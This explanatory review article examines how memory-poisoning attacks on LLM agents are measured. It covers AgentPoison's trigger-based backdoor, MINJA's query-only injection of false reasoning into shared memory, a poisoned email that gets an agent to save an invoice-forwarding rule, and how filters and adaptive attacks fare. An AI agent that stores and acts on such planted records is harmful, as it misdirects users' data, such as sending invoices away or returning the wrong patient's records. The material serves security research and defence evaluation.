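# Measuring attacks on the memory of LLM agents: success rates, stealth and the limits of current safeguards

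## How agent memory works and how attacks on it are measured

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, works towards a goal over many steps. The model plans, calls software tools such as a mail client or a database, reads the results and decides what to do next. It works from the text in its context, the limited amount of text it can process at once. Each new session starts with an empty context, so the model cannot recall earlier sessions on its own. Developers therefore add a long-term memory, a store of records that the agent keeps between sessions and consults in later tasks. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) defines memory as the ability to "persist, organize, and selectively recall information across interactions".

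Memory poisoning means getting a false or harmful record into that store so that it affects what the agent does later. It is closely related to prompt injection, in which an agent reads text in a web page or an email and wrongly treats it as an instruction. The effect of an ordinary prompt injection usually ends with the session, but a poisoned record stays in the store and can take effect after the attacker has left.

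Since 2024, researchers have measured how often such attacks work and how well safeguards stop them. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found no measure comparable across all studies except the attack success rate. Papers define even that rate differently, which partly explains why reported figures range from almost zero to almost 100%.

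### Writing, retrieving and using a record

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts agent memory by purpose. Factual memory holds knowledge about the user and the surroundings, such as a delivery address or a preferred file format. Experiential memory holds what the agent learned by doing tasks, such as a past request and the steps that solved it, which the agent can imitate when a similar request arrives. Working memory holds notes for the current task. An attacker who wants a lasting effect targets factual memory with a made-up fact about the user, or experiential memory with a bad worked example.

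*Learning to Remember* (2026), another survey, compares memory systems by what they write, where they store it, and how they retrieve, update or forget it. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that shows the order of these steps. At the start of every session, the memory system searches its store for records relevant to the user's request and gives them to the agent, which then does the task. When the session closes, the memory system receives a transcript, including everything that the tools returned, and writes to the store. Memory systems seldom copy the text word for word. Some extract single facts, others merge new material into old entries or link it into a graph, and in some designs the agent's own model selects what to save during the conversation.

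Many systems retrieve records by similarity. An embedding model turns each record and each request into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the system returns the few records closest to the request. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) also tested two other designs. In one, a second LLM picks the relevant records, and in the other, the system puts every record into the context every time.

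Suppose an assistant handles invoices for a small firm. In March the owner asks for invoices as PDF files, and the assistant saves that preference. When she asks it to bill a client in April, the memory system returns the preference to the model, and the assistant sends a PDF. Yang and colleagues describe a case in which an email in the owner's inbox falsely says she wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An assistant without memory might leak one invoice if it acted on this email, but an assistant with memory may save the claim as a preference and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has left the context. By then the entry may look like any other preference, unless the system also keeps its provenance, the record of where a memory entry came from.

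The attack fails if the memory system drops the claim when writing to memory, if later requests do not retrieve the record, or if the model reads the record and disregards it. The false claim can also spread, because when an agent acts on it, the transcript of that action is stored in memory too. In A-MEM, one of the five memory systems that Yang and colleagues tested, about 40 per cent of the later tasks in which the false claim resurfaced involved a record derived from the first one, either alone or alongside the original. Deleting the original entry would not have removed the claim from those memory stores.

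### Who the attacker is

Studies differ considerably in how much access they give the attacker. The most permissive let the attacker write directly to the memory store. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) presented what they call the first backdoor attack on agents of this kind. They placed a few malicious worked examples in the store and chose a trigger phrase so that any request containing it would retrieve those examples. They tested the attack on agents for driving, question answering and health records. They defended the assumption of direct access by noting that third parties host some stores and that some knowledge bases draw on pages anyone can edit.

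An attacker who is an ordinary user has much less access, and can only type requests and read the answers. Some services keep one memory for all their users, so this attacker can target the other users of the same service. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) assumed this setting for their attack, MINJA, in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*.

An outsider has no account but controls a document, web page or email that the agent will read on somebody else's behalf. In the version that Pulipaka and colleagues tested, the outsider cannot see the model, its standing instructions or the memory store, and takes no part in the later conversation where the false record appears. Yang and colleagues let the attacker make one addition to one tool result and do nothing after that.

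A *black-box* attacker can only query a system and observe its output, a *white-box* attacker can inspect the model's internals, and a *grey-box* attacker has partial knowledge. A paper's label can be misleading because an agent has several parts, and the attacker's access may differ between them. Chen and colleagues, for example, assumed white-box access to the embedding model, which is separate from the LLM that carries out the agent's tasks.

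These assumptions affect what a study can measure. An attacker with direct access to the memory can store the record by definition, so a study that assumes such access has no result to report for that stage. The assumptions also affect which defences are useful. Giving each user a separate memory blocks an attacker who is an ordinary user of a shared memory, unless they hijack an account. It does not stop a poisoned email, because the victim's own agent reads the email and writes to the victim's own memory.

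### Four rates and how they multiply

Each stage of the loop has its own measure:

- The **injection rate** is the share of attempts that put the attacker's record into the store. Pulipaka and colleagues abbreviate it IR, Dong and Yang with their colleagues ISR.
- The **retrieval rate** is the share of stored malicious records that the memory system brings back into the agent's context in a later task.
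- The **usage rate** is the share of cases in which the agent acts on a malicious record, given that the memory system has retrieved it.
- The **end-to-end success rate** is the share of all attempts that pass every stage.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. It is a looser term, since each study chooses its own cases.

If each rate counts only the cases that survived the stage before, the end-to-end rate is their product:

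end-to-end rate = injection rate × retrieval rate × usage rate

In a hypothetical attack attempted 200 times, the false record enters the store in 160 attempts, an injection rate of 80 per cent. A later task retrieves it in 80 of those 160, a retrieval rate of 50 per cent. The agent acts on it in 60 of those 80, a usage rate of 75 per cent. The attack therefore succeeds in 60 of 200 attempts, or 30 per cent, which is the product of the three rates (0.80 × 0.50 × 0.75). Researchers could truthfully report 80, 75 or 30 per cent in the abstract, depending on which rate they chose.

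Multiplying the success rates of each stage may not give the true end-to-end rate when those rates come from different sets of cases. Pulipaka and colleagues measured the stages separately, giving every model the same number of planted memories in the second half of the experiment, because a model that had resisted most injections would otherwise have left too few cases to study. This keeps the later rates interpretable, but multiplying them by the earlier ones assumes that the memories a model would have accepted are as dangerous as those it would have refused. They therefore report combined end-to-end rates separately.

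Yang and colleagues instead calculate the retrieval rate over every task after the poisoned one, including tasks in runs where the memory system had stored nothing harmful. The table gives their results for untuned attack texts, with GPT-5.6-Luna as the agent's model and 93 task sequences, each from a single field (office, travel, banking or messaging).

| Memory system | Record enters the store | Later tasks that retrieve it | Agent acts, given retrieval | Later tasks with a successful attack | Runs with at least one success |
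|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% | 38.7% |

For A-MEM, 0.898 × 0.234 gives the 21.0 per cent in the fifth column, and the other rows work the same way. The product leaves out the share in the second column, because including it would penalise the attack twice for runs in which the record never reached the store. For Mem0, including it would give 4.8 per cent instead of the measured 7.9. Dong and colleagues' ASR needs similar care, since they test the agent whether or not the injections worked.

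The two systems rank differently for safety in the last two columns. Attacks succeeded at least once in more runs on Graphiti than on Letta, but they affected only half as large a share of tasks, because successful attacks on Letta kept recurring within the same runs. The count by runs is more useful if a single leaked invoice would be a disaster, while the count by tasks is more informative for harms such as a steady bias in shopping advice.

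In *AgentPoison*, the headline success rate is well above the end-to-end result. The abstract puts the average attack success rate above 80 per cent. In the body of the paper, Chen and colleagues report that retrieval succeeded in 81.2 per cent of cases on average, that the agent produced the intended action in 59.4 per cent of the cases with a successful retrieval, and that the intended effect on the environment occurred in 62.6 per cent of all cases. The last figure can exceed the product of the first two, about 48 per cent, because of how the team defined success. They counted a retrieval as successful only if every record returned was poisoned, but scored the final effect, such as a collision, over all test cases, so a collision could count even where the retrieval had not.

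Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine success rates for jailbreaks, attacks that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. They argue that a measured success rate estimates an underlying probability, and that two rates are worth comparing only if their underlying probabilities are comparable. In their medical example, a new treatment isn't shown to be better because its two-year survival rate is higher than the old treatment's three-year rate. Comparing one team's success rate on single tries with another's on the best of several is the same mistake. An attack that works one time in ten will work at least once in ten independent tries about 65 per cent of the time.

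### Four kinds of stealth

A poisoned record does more harm if it goes unnoticed, and most attack papers claim some degree of stealth. Such a claim means little unless the paper specifies who or what failed to notice the record.

A content filter judges a text by its wording or meaning, using a list of keywords or another model. Chen and colleagues tested their trigger against a filter that rejects requests whose wording a language model rates as improbable. The attack still had its final effect in 47.2 per cent of cases on the driving agent and 61.2 per cent on the question-answering agent. A defender could also filter the stored records, but this test covered only a filter on the user's request, which contained the trigger.

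Statistical checks compare a record with the rest of the store. One such check might look for records whose embeddings lie far from all the others, while a consensus check flags a record that disagrees with the other records in memory. A record with innocent wording can still stand out if, for example, it is the only one that names a particular address for invoices. But when the store has few entries on a subject, a consensus check can miss a false record because no other record contradicts it.

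Tests of an agent's performance at its normal work, which researchers call utility, catch an attack only if it makes that performance worse. *AgentPoison* lowered accuracy on requests without the trigger by 0.74 per cent on average, as expected of an attack that stays inactive until a certain phrase appears, so an operator watching only accuracy would have had no reason to investigate. The results also depend on which test is used. Yang and colleagues found that poisoning largely preserved task performance, but when they asked the agents about earlier harmless conversations, three of the five memory systems, A-MEM, Graphiti and Mem0, answered less accurately than they had without the poison.

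An attack is stealthy towards the user if she doesn't notice that the agent has saved something, or doesn't connect it with the agent's odd behaviour later. Measuring this requires testing the agent with users, because filter scores and accuracy figures don't show what people notice. Chen and colleagues, for example, describe their trigger as stealthy because its text scores as natural under a small language model, which is evidence about whether filters would catch it, not whether users would.

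### Why a good filter can still raise mostly false alarms

A filter's true-positive rate is the share of malicious items that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. These rates don't depend on how common attacks are, but the share of alarms that are real does. That share matters to an operator because she sees only the alarms.

Imagine a service that writes 100,000 memory records a day, 10 of them malicious. Its filter catches 90 per cent of malicious records and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones, which sounds respectable. It will flag 9 of the 10 malicious records. It will also flag 1 per cent of the 99,990 harmless ones, about 1,000. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Written out, with *p* for the share of records that are malicious:

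share of alarms that are real = (true-positive rate × *p*) ÷ (true-positive rate × *p* + false-positive rate × (1 − *p*))

On a laboratory test set that is half malicious and half harmless, 99 per cent of the same filter's alarms would be correct, solely because malicious records make up a larger share of the data. For half of the alarms in the invented service to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009 per cent, or roughly one false alarm per 11,000 harmless records.

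The harm from false alarms depends on how the service handles flagged records. If it silently discards them, users lose one in a hundred of the records they wanted the agent to keep, which some may accept. If an employee reviews each alarm, she will read about 110 harmless records for every malicious one, and her attention will probably lapse. An attack study that reports how many malicious records a filter caught, but not its false alarm rate, doesn't show whether the filter is practical to use.

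### Small samples, unreliable judges and attackers who adapt

Agent experiments are slow and cost money, so many published success rates come from a few dozen trials. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. If the experiment were repeated many times, at least 95 per cent of the intervals calculated at the usual 95 per cent level would contain the true rate. For an attack that succeeds in 24 of 30 trials, the measured rate is 80 per cent and the exact interval runs from about 61 to 92 per cent. Another attack that scored 70 per cent on 30 trials might well be more effective than this one.

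If a defence stops all 50 attacks in a test, the true success rate of attacks may still be several per cent. If it were 7 per cent, each attack would fail with probability 0.93, and all 50 would fail with probability 0.93^50, or about 2.7 per cent. That is unlikely but possible, so the exact 95 per cent interval runs from 0 to about 7 per cent. Similarly, a filter that flags none of 50 harmless records may still have a false-positive rate of several per cent, which would mean thousands of false alarms a day in the invented service above.

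The bootstrap, a popular way of computing confidence intervals, fails when no attack succeeds in a test. It draws new samples at random from the observed results and measures how much the success rate varies among them. If the observed results contain no success, no new sample can contain one either, so the interval has zero width. Pulipaka and colleagues use the bootstrap, so several cells in their tables read "0.0±0.0". One of these cells covers 100 conversations in which GPT-5.4 never acted on a planted memory unrelated to the user's question. An exact interval for 0 in 100 extends to about 3.6 per cent.

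Trials that share a memory also provide less information than the same number of independent trials. The 93 task sequences in Yang and colleagues' table contain 802 sessions, but if a false record persists in one sequence's memory, many of that sequence's sessions will go wrong. The effective sample size for estimating uncertainty is therefore closer to 93 than to 802.

Some attack outcomes are easy to check with a program, such as whether an email went to a given address. Others require interpretation, and for these researchers increasingly use an LLM judge, a language model that reads the record of a test case and decides whether the attack succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues stress that the judge is only a proxy for the criterion researchers care about, and often a poor one. Its errors distort low success rates most. Suppose 20 of 1,000 test cases are real successes, and the judge recognises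 95 per cent of successes but mistakes 5 per cent of failures for successes. It will count 19 of the 20 successes plus 49 of the 980 failures, and report a rate of 6.8 per cent instead of 2. With 600 real successes, the same judge would report 59 per cent, close to the true 60. So a judge that is good enough to show that an attack works may be useless for showing that a defence has nearly eliminated it. More trials will not help, because the judge's error rates stay the same.

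Judges also apply different standards. Yang and colleagues count a record as stored even if only a fragment of the attacker's meaning survives the rewriting, while Pulipaka and colleagues require the saved memory to match the attacker's intended meaning. A 98 per cent injection rate under the looser standard and a 90 per cent rate under the stricter one would therefore not show which system is easier to poison. In the *MemoryDojo* experiments, GPT-5.6-Luna was the judge and, in the main runs, also the agent. This need not bias the results, but a check by people or an unrelated model would be reassuring.

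All these measures are based on a fixed attack, but a real attacker who meets a defence will look for a way round it. Researchers imitate this with an adaptive attack, which they adjust to the particular defence it faces. Testing only a fixed attack can make a defence look much stronger than it is. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a set of protective instructions that an automatic optimiser had refined. With these instructions in place, the original attack planted its false memory in 6.2 per cent of cases on the model Kimi-K2.6. After the researchers adapted the attack to the defended system, it succeeded in 64.6 per cent of cases.

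Tuning the attack text raises success rates even when there is no defence to evade. When Yang and colleagues had an LLM refine the text for each memory system, the share of later tasks with a successful attack on Letta rose from 15.3 to 46.3 per cent, almost entirely because the agent acted on the record more often once it had retrieved it. The figures in the table above are therefore closer to a minimum than to a prediction of how often attacks will succeed.

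A low success rate under adaptive attack is better evidence for a defence than a low rate under a fixed one, but its value depends on how hard the researchers searched for an effective attack, and that search can fail. Against a simpler set of protective instructions on GPT-5.4, the adapted attack of Pulipaka and colleagues planted memories that would steer the agent's actions in 56.0 per cent of cases, compared with 83.5 per cent for the unadapted attack. An attacker can use whichever works better, so the higher figure is the fair measure of that defence.

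## Poisoning shared memory through ordinary queries

MINJA targets agents that keep one memory for all their users. The paper first appeared in March 2025 as *A Practical Memory Injection Attack against LLM Agents* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025), and a revised version followed at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference the same year. It became a reference point for later work. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes research on defences as limited and mostly concerned with attacks of the MINJA and AgentPoison types. MINJA's main experiments used agents running on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed, so the success rates below are historical results and should not be read as estimates for current products.

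### An attacker with an ordinary account

The attacker cannot alter other people's requests. They pick a victim term, such as one patient's number, and a target, such as another patient's number, then send a series of requests that lead the agent to reason as if the first patient's data were stored under the second number. The agent saves its answers as worked examples. When a clinician later asks about the first patient, the memory system retrieves the most similar past requests, and the agent imitates the reasoning attached to them and looks up the second patient instead.

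Because the agent writes the false record itself, the attack depends heavily on which records the agent stores. In the general setting Dong and colleagues describe, feedback from the user who made a request determines whether its record is stored, which gives no protection when that user is the attacker. Of the three agents in the experiments, only the shopping agent followed such a rule, keeping requests it had carried out correctly, while the other two stored everything.

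The team counted an injection as successful when the agent produced the attacker's reasoning in answer to an ordinary request, so their injection rate mostly measures how often the model complied with the attacker. The agents also saved their answers without the extraction or rewriting that removes some false claims in other memory systems, which is one reason to expect very high injection rates.

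### Three agents and four datasets

EHRAgent answers clinicians' questions by writing and running code on a database of health records. Dong and colleagues tested it on two databases, MIMIC-III and eICU. The attack made the agent confuse one patient with another in MIMIC-III, and one medicine with another in eICU. They ran RAP, a shopping agent, in Webshop, a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products, where the attack made it replace one kind of product with another. They built the third agent themselves to answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects. The attack made it give a wrong letter whenever a question contained a certain word.

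The tests covered six settings, with EHRAgent running on GPT-4 and the other two agents on both GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Each setting had nine victim-target pairs, each tested in a separate experiment. In each experiment, the team mixed 15 attack requests (10 on MMLU) in random order with 50 harmless requests from other users (30 on MMLU). They then sent 30 test requests containing the victim term (10 on MMLU) and counted how many answers followed the attacker's reasoning.

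This design favours the attacker because the harmless requests never mentioned the victim term. Except perhaps in the few starting examples, the memory therefore held no genuine records about the victim to compete with the false ones. In a hospital, staff would presumably have asked about the same patient before, leaving genuine records in the memory.

The malicious records also probably outnumbered the harmless ones. The memory started empty, or with four examples for EHRAgent. Each attack request went through several rounds, and every successful round added a malicious record. On MIMIC-III, 15 requests over five rounds could leave as many as 75 malicious records beside 54 harmless ones, or about 58 per cent of the total. The same calculation for MMLU gives two thirds. An attacker could hardly reach such a share in a service with many active users.

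### How often the attack worked

Averaged over the six settings, the injection rate was 98.2 per cent and the attack success rate 76.8 per cent. The settings differ a good deal:

| Dataset and model | Injection rate | Attack success rate | Lowest and highest pair | Change in ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III, GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% | 43.3–76.7% | −0.7 points |
| eICU, GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% | 86.7–96.7% | 0.0 points |
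| Webshop, GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% | 56.7–96.7% | −1.5 points |
| Webshop, GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% | 93.3–100% | −0.7 points |
| MMLU, GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% | 40–100% | −10.0 points |
| MMLU, GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% | 30–100% | −10.0 points |

Dong and colleagues write that the attack success rate is above 70 per cent "on most datasets", but their table shows this for only two of the four, eICU and Webshop. The MMLU figures are coarse because each pair had only ten test questions. The pair with a 30 per cent success rate had three successes, which gives an exact 95 per cent interval of about 7 to 65 per cent. When the team repeated the tests three times on three of the pairs, the standard deviation for each pair was below 6 points. This suggests that results vary little by chance between runs, but the table shows larger variation between pairs, and it includes only nine pairs.

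On Webshop, attack success rose from 77.4 to 98.9 per cent when the newer GPT-4o replaced GPT-4. The team also tested the MMLU agent with DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, and measured attack success above 90 per cent. Models that are better at learning from examples may also be better at learning from bad ones, though three models are too few to establish a trend. The small model Llama-2-7B answered only 19.3 and 17.1 per cent of the questions correctly on the two pairs reported, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. The team reasonably argued that little can be learned from attacking an agent that cannot do its task.

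The attack succeeded less often than the injection, which the paper attributes to retrieval. During the injection stage, the attacker's requests resemble each other, so the agent easily retrieves earlier malicious records, which encourage it to produce more of the same. A victim's request can be about anything, and the closest past requests may be harmless. This explanation is plausible, but the results don't separate the retrieval rate from the usage rate. It is therefore unclear how many of the failures on MIMIC-III occurred because the agent didn't retrieve a malicious record, and how many because it saw one and didn't follow it. The choice of embedding model seems to matter less, since the attack remained effective on EHRAgent with all six models tested.

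The success rate also does not measure harm. It counts any answer that contains the attacker's reasoning, whether or not the agent would have done the task well without the attack. In a patient database lookup, the wrong reasoning will usually produce the wrong patient's data, but the success rate does not measure how often a clinician would act on it.

### What an operator or a user might notice

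Dong and colleagues call MINJA stealthy partly because the agents kept doing their other work about as well as before. They measured this with requests that did not contain the victim term. On MIMIC-III, eICU and Webshop, the average loss was at most 1.5 points. Changes for individual pairs ranged from a 13.3-point drop to a 10-point gain, but each of these figures is based on 30 requests, so the largest change amounts to only four requests.

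MMLU is different. Performance fell by 10 points on average, and none of the nine pairs improved. The authors put the loss down to a shortage of harmless examples: on average, 1.8 of the 5 records retrieved for a question were malicious. When the agent retrieved eight records instead of five, the loss shrank to 4.4 points, which supports them. But even if this is right, the loss is still a side effect of the poisoning that an operator could see. (The first version of the paper gives exactly the same nine changes for GPT-4o as for GPT-4. Chance could produce this, but a copying error seems more likely, so the GPT-4o figure deserves less trust.)

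The study involved no human participants, so it has no data on whether users would notice the attack, though this would probably vary by task. On MMLU, the attack moved the answer four letters along the alphabet, turning A to D into E to H, which were not among the options. Anyone who read the answer would see that something was wrong, and a very short program could detect it too. A shopper who asked for one product and received another would also notice, though perhaps only after paying. A blood value from the wrong patient's chart is probably the hardest error to notice, because it looks like any other blood value. The attack caused this kind of error on MIMIC-III, where it had its lowest success rate.

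### More harmless records in the store

If malicious records have to compete for retrieval, more harmless ones should weaken the attack. The team tested this on three pairs per dataset, varying the number of harmless requests from 25 to 100:

| Harmless requests | MIMIC-III, GPT-4 | eICU, GPT-4 | Webshop, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 68.9% | 95.6% | 98.9% |
| 50 | 61.1% | 87.8% | 97.8% |
| 75 | 44.4% | 82.2% | 96.7% |
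| 100 | 31.1% | 88.9% | 97.8% |

Attack success on MIMIC-III fell from 62 of 90 test requests to 28, with no comparable drop on the other two datasets. The injection success rate on MIMIC-III also fell, from 100 to 82.2 per cent, although Dong and colleagues write that it stayed above 90 per cent throughout.

They attribute this to the requests in MIMIC-III being short and similar in structure, even when they concern different patients. A harmless question about another patient's weight can be as close to the victim's question as a malicious record is. Presumably the name of a medicine or product affects an embedding more than a five-digit patient number does, which would explain why the attack was weakened less on eICU and Webshop.

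None of these tests reproduces the conditions of a busy service. Even with 100 harmless requests, malicious records could still have made up around 40 per cent of the MIMIC-III store. The success rate there was still falling at the last measurement, and these results don't show what it would be with ten thousand records. The flat results on eICU and Webshop don't guarantee that the attack would work at that scale either. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) call the original conditions "idealized" and repeat the attack under others.

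The number of attack requests also affected success on MIMIC-III. Reducing it from 15 to 10, with proportionately fewer harmless requests, lowered the success rate from 61.1 to 36.7 per cent, but increasing it to 20 also lowered the rate, to 52.2 per cent. On eICU, the rate stayed above 85 per cent in every case.

In another experiment, a second attacker targeted a memory that a first had already poisoned. The second attacker's success rate was 30.0 per cent on MIMIC-III and 70.0 per cent on eICU, compared with 50.0 and 86.7 per cent for a lone attacker. The paper suggests that the first attacker's records interfered. This may well be so, but the number of harmless records also seems to have differed. The run with two attackers included 100, while the figures for a lone attacker are identical to those from the main experiment, which used 50. On MIMIC-III, the additional harmless records alone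 might explain much of the difference. Each comparison also used a single victim-target pair.

### The detection test

In the revised version of the paper, the team tested whether a language model can spot the attack. They used GPT-4o as the detector, with either narrow instructions aimed at a particular kind of manipulation or general ones. They gave it 135 malicious items per dataset (90 for MMLU) and reported its false alarms on 50 harmless items with the general instructions.

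| Dataset | Narrow detector: malicious items caught | General detector: malicious items caught | General detector: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 131 of 135 (97.0%) | 123 of 135 (91.1%) | 34 of 50 (68%) |
| eICU | 130 of 135 (96.3%) | 121 of 135 (89.6%) | 3 of 50 (6%) |
| Webshop | 0 of 135 | 53 of 135 (39.3%) | 0 of 50 |
| MMLU | 0 of 90 | 29 of 90 (32.2%) | 2 of 50 (4%) |

Dong and colleagues conclude that filtering with a language model either "fails to generalize" or "suffers from high false positives". The first problem applies to the narrow detector, because it was nearly perfect on both sets of health records but useless elsewhere. The general detector had the second problem on MIMIC-III, where it flagged 91 per cent of the malicious items but also 68 per cent of the harmless ones. An alarm there raises the odds that an item is malicious by a factor of only 1.3 (91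 divided by 68).

On eICU the same calculation gives about 15. The general detector caught nine in ten malicious items and raised false alarms on 6 per cent of the harmless ones, a decent result for a filter that nobody had tuned to this form of attack. On Webshop and MMLU it raised few or no false alarms but missed most of the malicious items. So "high false positives" describes only one of the four datasets, and the paper's conclusion is stronger than its table supports.

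The eICU detector's alarms would be much less reliable if malicious items were rare. In the test, malicious items outnumbered harmless ones, and 121 of the 124 alarms were correct. If a hospital's agent handled 100,000 items, of which 100 were malicious, the detector would catch about 90 of those and wrongly flag about 6,000 of the other 99,900. Only about one alarm in 68 would be correct. This estimate is rough because the false-positive rate comes from only 50 items, 3 of which were wrongly flagged. The exact confidence interval for that rate runs from about 1.3 to 16.5 per cent, so the share of correct alarms could be anywhere from one in 15 to one in 185.

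There are too many of these alarms to review by hand. If the agent instead discards every flagged record, losing 6 per cent of its harmless worked examples may be acceptable if it stops 90 per cent of the malicious ones. Losing 68 per cent of the harmless examples, as on MIMIC-III, would make having a memory pointless.

An operator also may not need a detector that generalises. A hospital running a health-records agent would not mind if its filter failed on shopping requests, so the narrow detector, which caught 97.0 and 96.3 per cent of the attack, looks attractive. A stronger objection is that an attacker could change the form of the manipulation. The detector failed completely on Webshop and MMLU, where the manipulation took other forms, which suggests that this might be enough to evade it. The team did not adapt the attack to either detector, so it did not measure how often this would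 work.

The team did not re-measure the attack's success rate with a detector running, which is the figure that matters most to a defender. Their other results give some hints. On eICU, where the attack normally used 15 requests for each victim-target pair, the general detector missed 14 malicious items in total, or fewer than two per pair. On Webshop it missed 82, or about nine per pair. A cruder form of the attack on eICU lowered the injection rate from 93.3 to 75.6 per cent, but attack success fell only from 87.8 to 82.2 per cent. Blocking nine tenths of the malicious records might reduce attack success much more than blocking a quarter did, especially as the attack builds on its own earlier records and could stall without them. However, an attacker could also send more requests until enough got through, and only an experiment with the detector running would show which effect is larger.

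### Defences that the authors argued about without measuring them

Llama Guard is a language model that classifies requests and answers as safe or unsafe. In the first version of the paper, Dong and colleagues write that MINJA "can bypass" this kind of moderation because both the attacker's requests and the agent's answers look plausible. This is a prediction and should not count as a measured failure of Llama Guard, since the passage gives no detection rate, number of items or false alarm figures, and the appendix to that version contains no such test. The prediction may well be correct, because a false statement about where a patient's data are filed does not look like the dangerous content that moderation models are built to detect.

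The paper's case against cleaning up the memory afterwards rests on a single plot of embedded records from a poisoned memory. The plot was made with t-SNE, which reduces each embedding from hundreds of numbers to a point in two dimensions. Malicious and harmless points overlap, and the paper infers that the two kinds of record are hard to tell apart in embedding space. But t-SNE is designed to keep close neighbours close, and it distorts larger distances, so groups that overlap in the plot may be separable in the original space. Training a simple classifier on the embeddings and reporting its errors would have tested this.

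Filters that look only at requests will probably struggle against this attack. The attack requests start from questions that the team took unchanged from the datasets, and a finished malicious record contains only such a question on the request side. The false link between two patients is in the agent's answer, so a filter would need to read the answers, or check them against the patient database, to have a chance of detecting it.

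The MINJA paper also argues that the attack would work on agents that don't retrieve records by similarity, such as those that ask a language model to choose, but it doesn't test this experimentally.

These safeguards all check the content of requests, answers or records, but the attack also leaves a trace in who added the records. On MIMIC-III, one user would have sent about 75 requests about the same patient, and that user's records would have filled more than half of the memory. Limiting how many records one account can add, or requiring that the records the agent imitates come from several users, might have seriously hindered the attack. An attacker with many accounts could get around such rules with some extra effort.

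*MemPoison* (2026), which presents a different attack, supplies some of the missing measurements by also testing MINJA, for comparison, against two further defences. The first is a filter that discards candidate records whose wording a small language model rates as improbable, and the second uses another model to reword records and requests. As the filter was made stricter, it also discarded harmless records, and the agent became less accurate.

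The abstract of *MemIncept*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, describes effective memory injections as "often visibly malicious and easily detected" and says that harmless-looking ones often have less effect on the agent. The abstract doesn't name MINJA, and the paper introduces a new attack meant to avoid this trade-off, so the researchers have some interest in making earlier attacks look conspicuous. The narrow detector's results on health records fit the abstract's description fairly well, but its results on Webshop and MMLU do not.

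## The same attack against a memory that is already in use

In MINJA's original tests, only the attacker had asked the agent about the victim before the attack took effect. In January 2026, Sunil and colleagues repeated the attack on a health-records agent whose memory already held harmless records about the targeted patient. They also built a defence that gives every record a trust score. Their code repository is named after a University of Massachusetts course, so this was probably a student project, and parts of the write-up are inconsistent. But this test matters to anyone who runs such an agent, because a memory in daily use always contains earlier records.

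### Six harmless records

The team used one victim-target pair and one test question, about the length of a stay in intensive care. They tried 50 wordings of the attack on two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. In the baseline, the memory started empty, the attacker sent two requests and the agent retrieved up to three records. In the other runs, the memory already held six harmless records. Two concerned the same patient but answered different questions, and four were general health queries.

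| Harmless records at the start | Attack requests | Records retrieved | GPT-4o-mini: malicious record reaches the context | GPT-4o-mini: attack success | Llama-3.1-8B: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | up to 3 | 100% | 62% | 52.94% |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 26.67% | 6.67% | 0% |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 26% | 6% | 0% |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 50% | 20% | 13.33% |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 100% | 38% | 27.27% |

With an empty memory, the attack did about as well on GPT-4o-mini as it had on GPT-4 in the original MIMIC-III tests, but it failed more than nine times in ten when the memory already held only six harmless records.

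### Competition for a place in the context

If an agent retrieves three records at a time from a memory that contains only malicious ones, every record it retrieves is malicious. Once the memory also contains harmless records, a malicious record has to rank in the top three to have any effect.

The search method in this experiment made it especially hard for the attacker's records to compete with harmless ones. It used edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Two 70-character questions are at most 70 edits apart, even if they have nothing in common, while adding 100 characters to a question puts it 100 edits from the original. According to the study's description of the procedure, the stored attack requests still contained such extra text when the clinician's question arrived. Short harmless questions,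 even ones about other subjects, would therefore often have ranked above them.

This would also explain why doubling the number of attack requests made no noticeable difference. If the malicious records rank below the harmless ones, adding two more doesn't bring any of them into the context.

Retrieving more records helped the attacker because the search reached further down the list. The memory held only ten records, six harmless and four malicious, so retrieving ten returned all of them and guaranteed the 100 per cent in the table.

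Competition for places explains only part of the drop in attack success. If GPT-4o-mini had kept following malicious records 62 per cent of the time when it retrieved them, a retrieval rate of 26.67 per cent would have given a success rate of about 17 per cent, but the measured rate was 6.67 per cent. In the run with ten places, the agent retrieved all four malicious records every time but followed them in only 38 per cent of cases. The harmless records therefore seem to have also helped by giving the agent good examples to imitate, even when bad ones were in its context.

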